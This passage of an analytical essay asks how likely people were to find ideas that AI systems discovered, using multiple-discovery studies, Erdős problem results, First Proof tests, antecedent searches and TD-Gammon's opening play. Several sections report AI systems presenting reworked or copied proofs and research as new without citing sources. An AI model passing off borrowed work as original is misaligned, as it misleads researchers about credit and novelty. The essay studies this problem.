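These errors affect the count of multiples, and it is hard to say which error is larger. The long tail is better supported, since it appears in four datasets that researchers compiled in different ways. But it does not support the claim that discoveries are inevitable, because if a few ideas have a great many finders, the average number of finders is a poor guide to the number for a typical idea.

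### When some ideas are harder than others

The simplest explanation for a long tail is that ideas differ in how easy they are to find and in how many people are looking for them. A small change to the Poisson example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all ideas are easy, averaging 1.9 human finders over twenty years, and half are hard, averaging 0.1. The overall average is still one.

In this world, 60% of the discoveries people make are multiples, compared with 42% before. A historian who saw only that figure would think it even more likely that people would have found whatever an AI finds. But an idea picked at random now has only a 47% chance of a human finder within twenty years, down from 63%, because so many of the finders have crowded onto the same easy ideas. And an AI does not pick ideas at random:

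| Which ideas the AI finds | Share that are easy | Chance of a human finder within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones people find, in the same proportions | 95% | 81% |
| A random selection of all ideas | 50% | 47% |
| A random selection of what people have left after 20 years | 14% | 20% |
| The same remainder, but with hard ideas five times as likely | 3% | 12% |

The last two rows apply to old open problems. After twenty years people have found 85% of the easy ideas but only about 10% of the hard ones, so most of what remains is hard. Experts call an AI's result new only if people have not already found it, so every AI-originated idea has passed through this filter. The filter has removed most of the easy ideas about a conjecture from 1946, but very few about a question somebody raised last month.

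The fourth row adds the possibility that AI systems are best at finding what people tend to miss. The unit distance construction looks like an example, since it joined two specialities whose members rarely work on each other's problems. Nobody knows whether five is close to the right factor. If AI systems mostly repeat the kind of work people already do, the factor could be less than one, which would put the chance above 20%.

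### How often researchers are overtaken

More recent studies avoid the selection problem in the old lists. They start from a whole field or patent office and count how many of its discoveries were made independently more than once. Clancy's review describes five of these studies.

| What the study counted | Share with an independent finder |
|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
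| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| Pairs of biomedical papers that others habitually cite together | about 0.03% |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

The first figure comes from a survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. Of those who replied, 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumed that respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects, and doubled the figure to cover a whole project. In the same survey, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. The two answers are compatible, because a scientist who does forty projects, each with a 2.5% risk of being anticipated, has about a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once.

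The protein figure, from Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, is probably the most reliable. Structural biologists usually submit a finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished similar work without knowing of each other, including cases that would never have appeared in a historian's list.

The other three have clearer biases. The researchers who studied evolutionary medicine found 3,488 new technical words that later papers took up, and 197 of them (about 6%) had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The method based on shared citations misses many multiples because it can detect only papers that meet several strict conditions. The patent count relies on disputes over who invented something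 first. The US patent office decided 1,329 of these disputes between 1998 and 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

The 2–3% rate is far below the 42% of discoveries that were multiples in the Poisson example, and much of the difference comes from the time allowed. The studies mostly catch rivals who were already at work when the first finder published, so they measure how many people would find an idea within the length of a single project. For an AI-originated idea, we need to know how many would find it eventually. Clancy estimates the longer-term chance by assuming that somebody drops an idea and that the chance of a rival publishing it stays the same each year, as in the first section's model. If a project takes one year and the risk is 2–3%, the chance that somebody else publishes the idea within twenty years is 33–46%. If a project takes two years, the chance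 is 18–26%. If the risk is really 0.1% a year, it is about 2%.

These numbers apply to an average paper, and most papers are not important. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before work on it began, and found that far more teams worked on the promising proteins. The most popular group of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, Clancy calculates an 88% chance that somebody finds it within twenty years. He concludes that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people are trying to find them.

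If an AI solves a recent problem that many groups are known to be working on, people would probably have solved it soon without the AI. A surprising connection that nobody had thought worth pursuing is much more likely to have depended on the AI. Famous old problems are harder to judge, because many people have tried to solve them but failed for decades. Nearly all of that effort can also go into trying to prove the wrong answer, as it did with the unit distance conjecture.

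### Forestalled discoveries and real singletons

Merton thought that singletons were rarer than they appear, because the first announcement often ends other people's search. A forestalled discovery is one that others would have made if it hadn't already been announced. Counts of multiples leave these out, so they underestimate how often others would have found an idea independently.

A change in American patent rules provides some evidence that this happens. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, which could take years. It then began publishing most of them after 18 months. A study that Clancy cites compared applicants just before and just after the change, and found that early publication led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones, presumably because some inventors saw that they were too late and gave up.

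Any singleton can be explained away by saying that the first finder's announcement forestalled the others. If we always accept that explanation, no historical record could count as evidence against inevitability. A fair test needs cases in which the other researchers did not hear the announcement and kept searching.

The First World War partly cut scientists off from work done on the other side. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that scientists gave to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Scientists on the two sides did not keep making the same discoveries in parallel. A study of their papers' titles found that their subjects became less alike each year until the war ended.

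During the Cold War, Andrei Kolmogorov and his students in Moscow built up areas of mathematics that received far less attention in the United States. The mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for twenty years, even though he had asked everybody in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

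So some discoveries have no second finder for decades, even in a large and capable community. American mathematicians could use the Soviet results as soon as they read them, so lack of ability does not explain why they hadn't found them. In the earlier model's terms, *a* was low and *p* may have been quite high. The separation was also incomplete. Clancy notes that when it ended, neither the number of mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

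### When people and an AI reach the same idea

In a few known cases, people and AI systems have reached the same idea. In early 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, had spread to so many species of bacteria. The group had already found the answer in the laboratory but had not published it. A cf-PICI travels between cells in a virus-like particle. It makes the particle's shell itself, and the group's experiments showed that it can take the tail from several different viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days, whereas the group had spent years on the problem. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) described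 the test in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution*.

Much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper from the same group had shown that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take tails from viruses. *New Scientist* reported that the co-scientist could draw on this paper, and Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published before, but in separate pieces. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from a wide range of viruses. That step is much smaller than the group's years of work suggest, because those years included finding the pieces and doing the experiments.

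The hypothesis was within human reach, because people had reached it. But the test is very little evidence about AI-originated ideas in general, because it started with an idea people had found and checked whether the AI would find it too. The question here is how likely people are to find an idea that an AI has found, and that probability can be very different. Suppose people find 100 ideas, and an AI finds 90 of them and 900 others. The AI would pass nine out of ten tests like Penadés's, yet people would have found only about 9% of its ideas.

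A more dramatic coincidence involved the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. On 21 November, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

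Within hours of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft of a second proof in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The draft was by Alessandro Masullo, whose work Vakil described as "all human, with no AI". Vakil wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking it for months and that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to announce the result only after enough people had read it. Masullo had worked on the problem for twelve years, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026).

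If the draft had been correct and complete, it would have shown directly that people could prove the hypothesis without AI, and with the effort they were already making. But about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument, found with the help of AI models. According to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026), he also said that the proof could be accepted only once all doubts had been resolved to the community's satisfaction. On 23 November, Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted Conrad as saying that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision" and that experts could not yet judge whether the method works. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), was sceptical because of what he had heard about Masullo's earlier claims,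 though he stressed that he had never met Masullo.

For now the draft is a serious attempt at a proof, which is much weaker evidence than a proof. Famous problems attract many attempts, and most fail. If a list of independent discoveries included every unfinished proof of a famous theorem, almost any theorem would look easy to reach.

Masullo may still repair the draft, but the repaired version would be harder to interpret than the original. Anyone who works on it now knows that the hypothesis is true, can read Alpöge's account of his method, and can ask an AI model to look for gaps. Vakil also invited readers to fill any small gaps. Only the version from 20 November can show what a person had achieved independently, and its value as evidence depends on how much new mathematics the repair would need. If the problems are slips that Masullo and Conrad would have caught in their planned year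 of revision, the draft would still be good evidence that people could have reached the result without AI. If a central idea is missing, the draft would show little more than that someone was working on the problem.

The two arguments also have little in common. According to APPSO, Masullo extends a formula of Alain Connes from finitely many primes to all the primes at once. He then measures functions so coarsely that only the zeros of the zeta function near the critical line, where the hypothesis places them, affect the calculation. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. He and Claude adapted it with chains of theta lifts, a tool from another part of number theory. If both proofs were correct, the theorem would be a multiple, but each idea behind it would still be a singleton.

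The idea in Alpöge's proof may not be the AI's. He writes that he chose the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the result seemed to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent results from AI. Someone with Alpöge's plan might have made some progress without Claude, though Alpöge says he has little mastery of part of the mathematics the proof uses.

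Single coincidences like these come to public attention because they are striking. A better estimate would count how many results in a large batch of AI work overtook people who were close to finishing. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 would be suitable, and *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results in its 719 documents. If these were like the projects in Hagstrom's survey, with a 2.5% chance of a rival already at work, about nine of them would have overtaken somebody. Nobody appears to have published the actual number. Huiberts and Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, both complain that OpenAI did not attribute ideas properly, which makes it harder to tell which results overlap with human work. A mathematician whose half-finished proof has been overtaken may also see little reason to say so.

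An AI company could get better data by withholding some of its results for a year, much as the Protein Data Bank does with structures, and seeing which of them people publish in the meantime. With 372 results, it could expect people to find about nine if the discovery rate were 2.5% a year, and about 35 if it were 10%. This would delay useful results by a year, but the company would only need to withhold a random sample.

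### When two AI systems agree

AI systems also duplicate one another's discoveries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, takes a huge number of additions and multiplications by any method as the table grows. If two human groups had proved this on the same day, it would have been a classic multiple, and Merton would have taken it as a sign that existing knowledge had put the proof within reach.

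The fact that two AI systems found the proof shows that it was within reach of the AI of late 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about what people could have done. The companies train their models on much of the same literature and by similar methods, and both have been applying them to famous open problems. Whatever makes a proof accessible to one model, such as the capacity to carry out very long calculations or to draw on every branch of mathematics at once, probably makes it accessible to the other, whether or not people have the same capacity. A second success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but it would be evidence about people only if ideas that are easy for AI systems also tend to be easy for people, which is in doubt.

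The companies also learn from each other's results. Alpöge's account of how he came to see that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved includes recognising a version of Stepanov's method in an argument OpenAI had published.

Switching off a model's internet access removes only part of this problem. If a model rediscovers the unit distance construction without being able to search for it, the proof may still have been in its training data, if training continued after May 2026, or the prompt may have included a hint, as it did for GPT-5.5. If neither happened, the rediscovery is genuine, but it only increases the number of AI finders and leaves the number of human finders unknown.

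## How close the earlier literature came

An antecedent is an earlier human idea that contains all or part of an AI's idea. Antecedents are evidence about that particular idea, whereas rates of independent discovery describe whole groups of ideas. If people had already published most of a proof, someone would have needed to find only the missing part, which was probably easier than finding the whole proof. Experts can start looking for antecedents as soon as they have the AI's answer. But they may overlook some, and the ones they find can make the missing part look easier than it was.

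### How to search for antecedents

The search has five steps:

1. State the idea precisely, keeping the theorem apart from the idea that proves it, because the two can have different antecedents.
2. Break the idea into components, such as lemmas, constructions and choices of method.
3. Search for each component and each combination of components, including under other names and in other fields.
4. List the steps that nobody had taken before.
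5. Ask whether any expert knew all the components, and since when.

The third step is hard because different fields have different names for the same thing, and because an answer can be somewhere researchers rarely look. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that Problem 397 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's problems was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

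The fifth step needs dates because nobody can assemble an idea from existing parts until the newest part exists. So if a proof combines known parts, the time *t* in the first section's model should run from the date of the newest part, not the date of the problem. For example, if the proof of a conjecture from 1900 uses a lemma from 2020, people have had only six years to find that proof by combining known results.

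One can find out who knew all the parts of an idea by looking for authors who published on all of them, or for papers that cite work on all of them. If many people knew the parts for decades and nobody combined them, the last step was probably difficult or looked unpromising. If nobody knew all the parts, that alone may explain why they stayed separate.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome of the search | What people lacked | What it implies about reach |
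|---|---|---|
| The full result was already in print | A reference | Within reach, since a person had found it |
| The AI adapted a known proof | The observation that the proof carries over | Probably within reach of an expert who knew the proof and worked on the problem |
| The AI combined known parts in a new way | The combination | Depends on who knew the parts and how many other combinations looked as promising |
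| A component is itself new | The component | Unclear, since people invent new components too |

The boundary between a published answer and an adapted proof is not sharp. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used an AI pipeline to find open questions in papers and attempt them. They note that the answer to such a question may already be implicit in known results. Such a case could count as either, depending on how much work it takes to derive the answer from those results.

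The information scientist Don Swanson studied the third outcome before AI systems could produce it. His paper *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) pointed out that one paper may show that A affects B while another shows that B affects C. If nobody has read both, the link they imply between A and C goes unnoticed. His best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous, and papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous. Swanson, who was not a physician, read both literatures and proposed fish oil as a treatment.

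So a connection can go unnoticed without being hard to find. Swanson found this one by searching databases and reading, once he had decided to look for such links. In the first section's terms, the link had received almost no attention, but someone who looked for it had a high chance of success. The AI co-scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA was the same kind of connection.

### The Erdős problems

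Erdős left more than a thousand questions scattered across papers and letters, so it is often unclear whether anyone has answered them. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one that Bloom's website listed as open, and it gave him a reference to a solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more. In October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references that solved them. Weil deleted his post.

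Much of the confusion came from the word "open". Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that in practice it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

The same thing happened two months later, on Christmas morning. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written solution to Problem 333 and said he believed it was the first of its kind. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

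A study by Google DeepMind gives better figures, because it started from a fixed list of problems and counted the failures too. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia's own checks left 212 possible solutions. The mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these:

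| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

In five of the nine cases from the literature, Aletheia reported that a published solution existed. In the other four, it wrote a proof, and people later found an earlier one. Another four solutions appeared to be new, but two of them answered only part of a question, and a third followed immediately from published results. The team thought none of these four would make a research paper on its own.

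The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine as the team searched further, consulted outside experts and then released the work to the public. Every reduction came from the literature search, not from a mistake in the mathematics. The team found this search longer and harder than checking the proofs.

An AI system of late 2025 could solve only the easier problems on the list, which were also the ones people were most likely to have solved already. The high proportion, nine out of 13, therefore doesn't mean that most of the problems on the list had published answers. Feng and colleagues found it very unusual for human research to be redundant in this way. They suggest that the AI's solutions were so simple that they would have attracted no attention if they had come from people. A 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently didn't realise they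 had solved an Erdős problem. The counterexample to Problem 707 appeared in a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall, decades before Erdős asked the question.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, with the possible exception of Problem 1051. They made this judgement after the fact, but the evidence is better for the nine solutions in the literature, because people had already found them. These ideas were within reach on the assigned-expert reading. The answer is less clear on the actual-effort reading, because without the AI it might have taken years for anyone to notice that the existing proofs answered Erdős's questions.

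Terence Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the wiki's counts as of 30 June 2026. It listed 57 standalone AI results, 24 results for which people later found comparable literature, 37 that built on known literature, and 77 literature searches. If the groups do not overlap, people found comparable earlier work for 24 of the 81 results that AI had produced on its own, or 30%. That share is a minimum because people may still find more.

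Specialists are unlikely to have overlooked a complete published answer to a problem they had worked on for decades. For such problems, the search is less about whether the result existed and more about how much of its proof did. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom agrees that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved had been obscure and yielded to simple modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers. He and Tom Adamczewski then chose 68 difficult and interesting problems, all still open in August 2026, for a test. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with a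 small change to existing methods that people had missed.

### Borrowed proofs

The solution to Problem 728 is an example of an adapted proof. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, solved the problem with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier proof. But Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and it appears to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. An expert who knew that work would have had little left to work out.

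The First Proof project provides a more controlled comparison by testing AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and asked about 30 experts to referee the 39 resulting solutions. Seven of the problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions.

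Three systems solved Problem 2, a question in discrete geometry from Richard Schwartz, by translating a proof he had already published for an analogous problem. Several of the solutions followed his wording, in places line by line, and reused his terminology and labels (B, T, D and H) without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a similar submission from a human would have been flagged for plagiarism.

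They had tried to exclude problems with such a close antecedent. In April they tested the candidate problems on several AI models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and dropped two. One reduced immediately to a published result, and for the other a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models did not solve Problem 2, so they kept it. A month later, systems with up to 24 hours worked out how to adapt Schwartz's earlier proof to it. The result of an antecedent search therefore depends on the searcher's ability, because a searcher who doesn't see that two problems have the same structure will report that the AI's proof is new.

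Every First Proof problem was within human reach, because its contributor had solved it. On Problems 3, 5 and 9, some systems produced novel arguments that differed from the human solutions, and one of the novel arguments for Problem 5 impressed the referees. A search for antecedents of these arguments might have found none, which would have wrongly suggested that people could not have proved the theorems.

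Outside mathematics, borrowing can be harder to recognise because a research proposal has fewer exact steps to compare. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, including ten papers by The AI Scientist. They found that a significant portion of the documents seemed new but reworked existing research in ways that hid the source. Automated tools, including the plagiarism checker Turnitin, did not detect this reliably. In earlier evaluations, experts had scored AI and human proposals for novelty without being told to suspect plagiarism, so a high novelty score may show only that the expert did not remember the earlier paper.

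A model may also use a source without citing it because it absorbed the source in training. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning on the four problems it appeared to have solved independently and found no sign that it had copied the published proofs. But a model's written reasoning might not show what it learned in training, and the source could have reached the model indirectly. The source could also be something other than a paper. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had posted in the comments on that problem. A search of journals alone would miss that comment.

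If a person had already had the idea, it was within human reach, whether the model copied it or rediscovered it. That distinction matters a great deal in judging the model.

### A combination of known ideas and a new construction

In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs of two famous conjectures, and experts described their relation to earlier work very differently. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It allows zeros of the zeta function to lie off the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, as long as their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. In OpenAI's proof, that number is 7/8.

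According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI's proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at Georgia Tech, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He was well placed to judge because the proof relies partly on techniques he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

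This puts the proof in the third row of the table, but it doesn't follow that people were close to finding it. The ideas were well known and the problem was among the most famous in mathematics, so ignorance of the ideas is a poor explanation for why nobody had combined them. If number theorists believed that existing ideas were not enough, they had little reason to spend years recombining them, much as geometers had little reason to look for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. On the other hand, the problem's age makes it seem harder than it was. People have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, but they lacked Dunn and Radziwiłł's techniques for nearly all that time.

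The other result was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the constraints can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. Roughly, the conjecture is that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible in general. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI's proof introduces a completely new construction.

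The Unique Games proof is therefore the better candidate for an idea that experts could not have reached without the AI. Moshkovitz was a suitable expert who had spent years on the problem, and she had never seen the missing component. But people also invent constructions, and each of the "well-known ideas" in the quasi-Riemann proof was once new. A new component shows that people had more left to discover, but it doesn't show that they could not have discovered it.

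Dunn's description is also easier to establish than "completely new", because Dunn could point to the earlier work that the proof uses. "Completely new" means that no earlier work contains the construction, so a single earlier paper from any field could refute it. Moshkovitz's experience makes such a paper unlikely in her own area, but it is weaker evidence about distant fields.

How new a proof seems also depends on how finely one divides it, because any proof consists of familiar logical steps and any new proof is new as a whole. The most useful pieces to compare are those that experts already name, cite and reuse. By that standard, a construction made of ordinary algebra can still be new if nobody had built it before, and a proof made entirely of standard lemmas can be new only in how it combines them.

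### Novelty checks in Lean

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but a correct proof may be old. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes an experimental program that tries to check for novelty as well. A language model first translates a theorem's statement into Lean, and the program then runs a series of tests:

1. It tries six of Lean's automatic proof methods. If one of them proves the theorem within seconds, the theorem counts as trivial.
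2. It searches Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, for the same theorem.
3. If it finds nothing there, it searches two indexes of theorems in ordinary mathematical language, one with 9.2 million statements and the other with 8.07 million. A language model compares the candidates with the original, and the program ignores papers that appeared later.
4. If Mathlib does contain the theorem, the program can compare the two proofs to see whether the new one takes a different route.

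The comparison uses the earlier results that each proof relies on. If proof *A* relies on the set P(*A*) and proof *B* on the set P(*B*), the Jaccard distance between them is

*d* = 1 − |P(*A*) ∩ P(*B*)| / |P(*A*) ∪ P(*B*)|

The distance between two proofs is 0 when they rely on exactly the same results and 1 when they share none. Porto compared two proofs that √2 is irrational. Together they used 18 results, five of which they shared, so the distance was 1 − 5/18, or 0.72, and the program counted them as different.

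This works less well when the translation changes the proof. Euclid and Euler proved in quite different ways that there are infinitely many primes. In Lean, both proofs ended up citing the same Mathlib theorem, and the distance between them was only 0.5. The program measures the distance between two Lean files, and it is not known how closely this matches the distance between the ideas.

Porto tested the search on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because the results were already known, so an antecedent certainly existed. He found 26 usable ones and studied five in depth, along with five ordinary papers for comparison. The program translated seven of the ten statements. Porto read the translations and judged all four from withdrawn papers faithful, but none of the three from ordinary papers. He had chosen the translation model for its performance on the withdrawn papers. During development,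 one file had defined a "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "true". Lean accepted the definition because it contained no logical error, but a search based on it would have been meaningless.

Gaps in the indexes are another limit. Withdrawn papers tended to duplicate results from before mathematicians posted their work online, and the indexes often lack those results. Better methods of comparing statements can't find a theorem that isn't in the index. The test set is also hard to rebuild, because the preprint server deletes a paper's source files when the author withdraws it.

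Even a perfect version of this program would answer only part of the question, because it looks mainly for earlier statements of a theorem and compares proofs only if the theorem is already in Mathlib. A first proof of a famous conjecture would therefore count as new even if the AI had taken every step from published papers. Another tool, PriorProof, checks whether a proof's techniques occur in a dated collection of formal proofs. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that a technique's absence from that collection does not prove that it is new, and most mathematics is written only in ordinary language. These tools can find some complete antecedents with little effort, but experts still have to look for partial ones.

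### Missed and misleading antecedents

Failing to find an idea in the literature is stronger evidence that it is new if the search was likely to find any earlier source. Suppose an AI correctly answers 100 obscure questions, 50 of the answers are already in print, and a careful search finds 80% of those. The search will miss 10, so 60 answers will look new when only 50 are. A second search with the same success rate would leave 52 answers that look new, 2 of them wrongly, if it were independent of the first. In practice, two searches often miss the same papers, such as old papers, papers in other languages and papers that never mention the problem by name.

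The DeepMind team fared worse, as its count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four. Careful curators also overlook earlier work. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a group theory problem after a review found the answer in the literature. A claim that nobody has found an antecedent is therefore most convincing when the problem is well studied and specialists from every field the proof draws on have had time to read it.

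The opposite mistake is to think an earlier result suggested the idea when it didn't suggest any particular next step. Once experts know which three results a proof combines, the path from those results to the theorem looks short. Beforehand, they would have had to pick out that combination from many others. A field with 1,000 known techniques has about 166 million sets of three. Experts wouldn't need to consider most of these, but even if they could rule out all but one in 10,000, more than 16,000 would remain.

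One way to estimate how strongly an earlier result pointed towards the new idea is to check whether the papers that cited it took the next step. Suppose 300 papers cited it and none did. If each had a 1% chance of taking that step, the probability that all 300 would miss it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance per paper was probably below 1%. This estimate applies to people who were mostly working on something else. An expert who knew the earlier result while working on the open problem would have had a better chance. The most important facts are how many such experts there were and whether any of them had considered the step and rejected it.

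## Ideas that people had already had and dismissed

Experts sometimes know an idea and reject it. Several celebrated machine ideas turned out to be ones that people had tried and abandoned, or that teachers had warned their students against. A literature search would count such an idea as within reach, because a person had it first, but a field gains little from an idea that it treats as a mistake. It therefore helps to divide a discovery into three steps:

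1. *Producing* the idea, which means thinking of it as a possibility.
2. *Judging* it correctly, which means seeing that it is worth using or pursuing.
3. *Working it out* far enough to show what it is worth.

Jacob Tsimerman stopped at the second step on the unit distance conjecture. He thought of letting the degree of the number fields grow but judged the idea unpromising.

Games offer the best evidence about rejected ideas, because players record their moves and strong programs can estimate what a rejected move was worth. In many games, listing the possible moves is also very easy. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that backgammon has an average of about 20 legal moves per dice roll, so a patient beginner could list them all. When a program surprises experts with a single move, they could have listed that move themselves but misjudged its value.

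### The opening split in backgammon

TD-Gammon was a neural network that Gerald Tesauro trained by having it play backgammon against itself. Its best-known influence on human play was on the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Players use the larger number to bring a checker (a playing piece) down from the 13-point and have two main ways to play the one. Slotting moves a single checker onto the player's own 5-point, a valuable place to build a block, but the opponent may hit it and send it back to the start. Splitting moves one of the two rearmost checkers forward one space, which gains less but risks very little.

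Nearly all experts were still slotting with these rolls when TD-Gammon appeared. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated splitting higher than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting with these rolls had virtually disappeared from competition.

The split had been the accepted play with a 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s, according to Robertie's *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006). Then a wave of strong chess players took up backgammon and developed a "pure" style, in which they tried to build a blockade quickly and accepted the risks. They beat the older players, whose cautious style came to seem "antiquated and wimpy", in the words of The Gammon Press. The split disappeared along with that style.

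So people had already had the idea and judged it twice, both times on poor evidence. The older players had no tools for measuring risk and chose the safer move. The purists won more, but they differed from their opponents in many ways, so no one could tell from their results whether this move had helped.

Ordinary play could hardly have settled the question. Suppose that a quarter of games end in a gammon, which counts double, and that one play is better than the other by 0.02 points per game. A single game then has a variance of about 1.75. If players record *n* games with each play, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(3.5/*n*). The true difference is twice the standard error when *n* is 14/0.02², or 35,000. A given opening roll comes up in only one game in 15, so players would have to record about a million games to get 35,000 with each play.

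A computer rollout is much faster. The program sets up the position after each candidate play and finishes the game thousands of times with different dice rolls. It plays both sides in every game, so differences in skill between the supporters of the two plays cannot distort the comparison.

The program's own weaknesses, however, can affect which play it prefers. Some top players objected that early programs undervalued slotting because it often leads to back games, which the programs played badly. In a back game, a player who has fallen behind waits deep in the opponent's territory for a chance to hit. *Opening Rolls* (Woolsey, 1995) gave a similar warning and already rated slotting and splitting about equal with a 2-1. The objection was partly right. As later programs improved at back games, the slot gained value with all three rolls and became the better play with a 2-1. The split remained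 clearly better with a 4-1 and slightly better with a 5-1.

Robertie explains the difference by where the other checker lands. With a 4-1, it lands on the 9-point, and 30 of the 36 possible next rolls then make a good blocking point, so the player doesn't need to risk the slot. With a 2-1, it lands on the 11-point, where it helps little, so the slot is worth the risk. The purists had slotted with all three rolls, and the older players had split because it was safe. Neither school seems to have had this rule, and it wasn't part of TD-Gammon's early verdict either. It came from people who studied the results of later programs.

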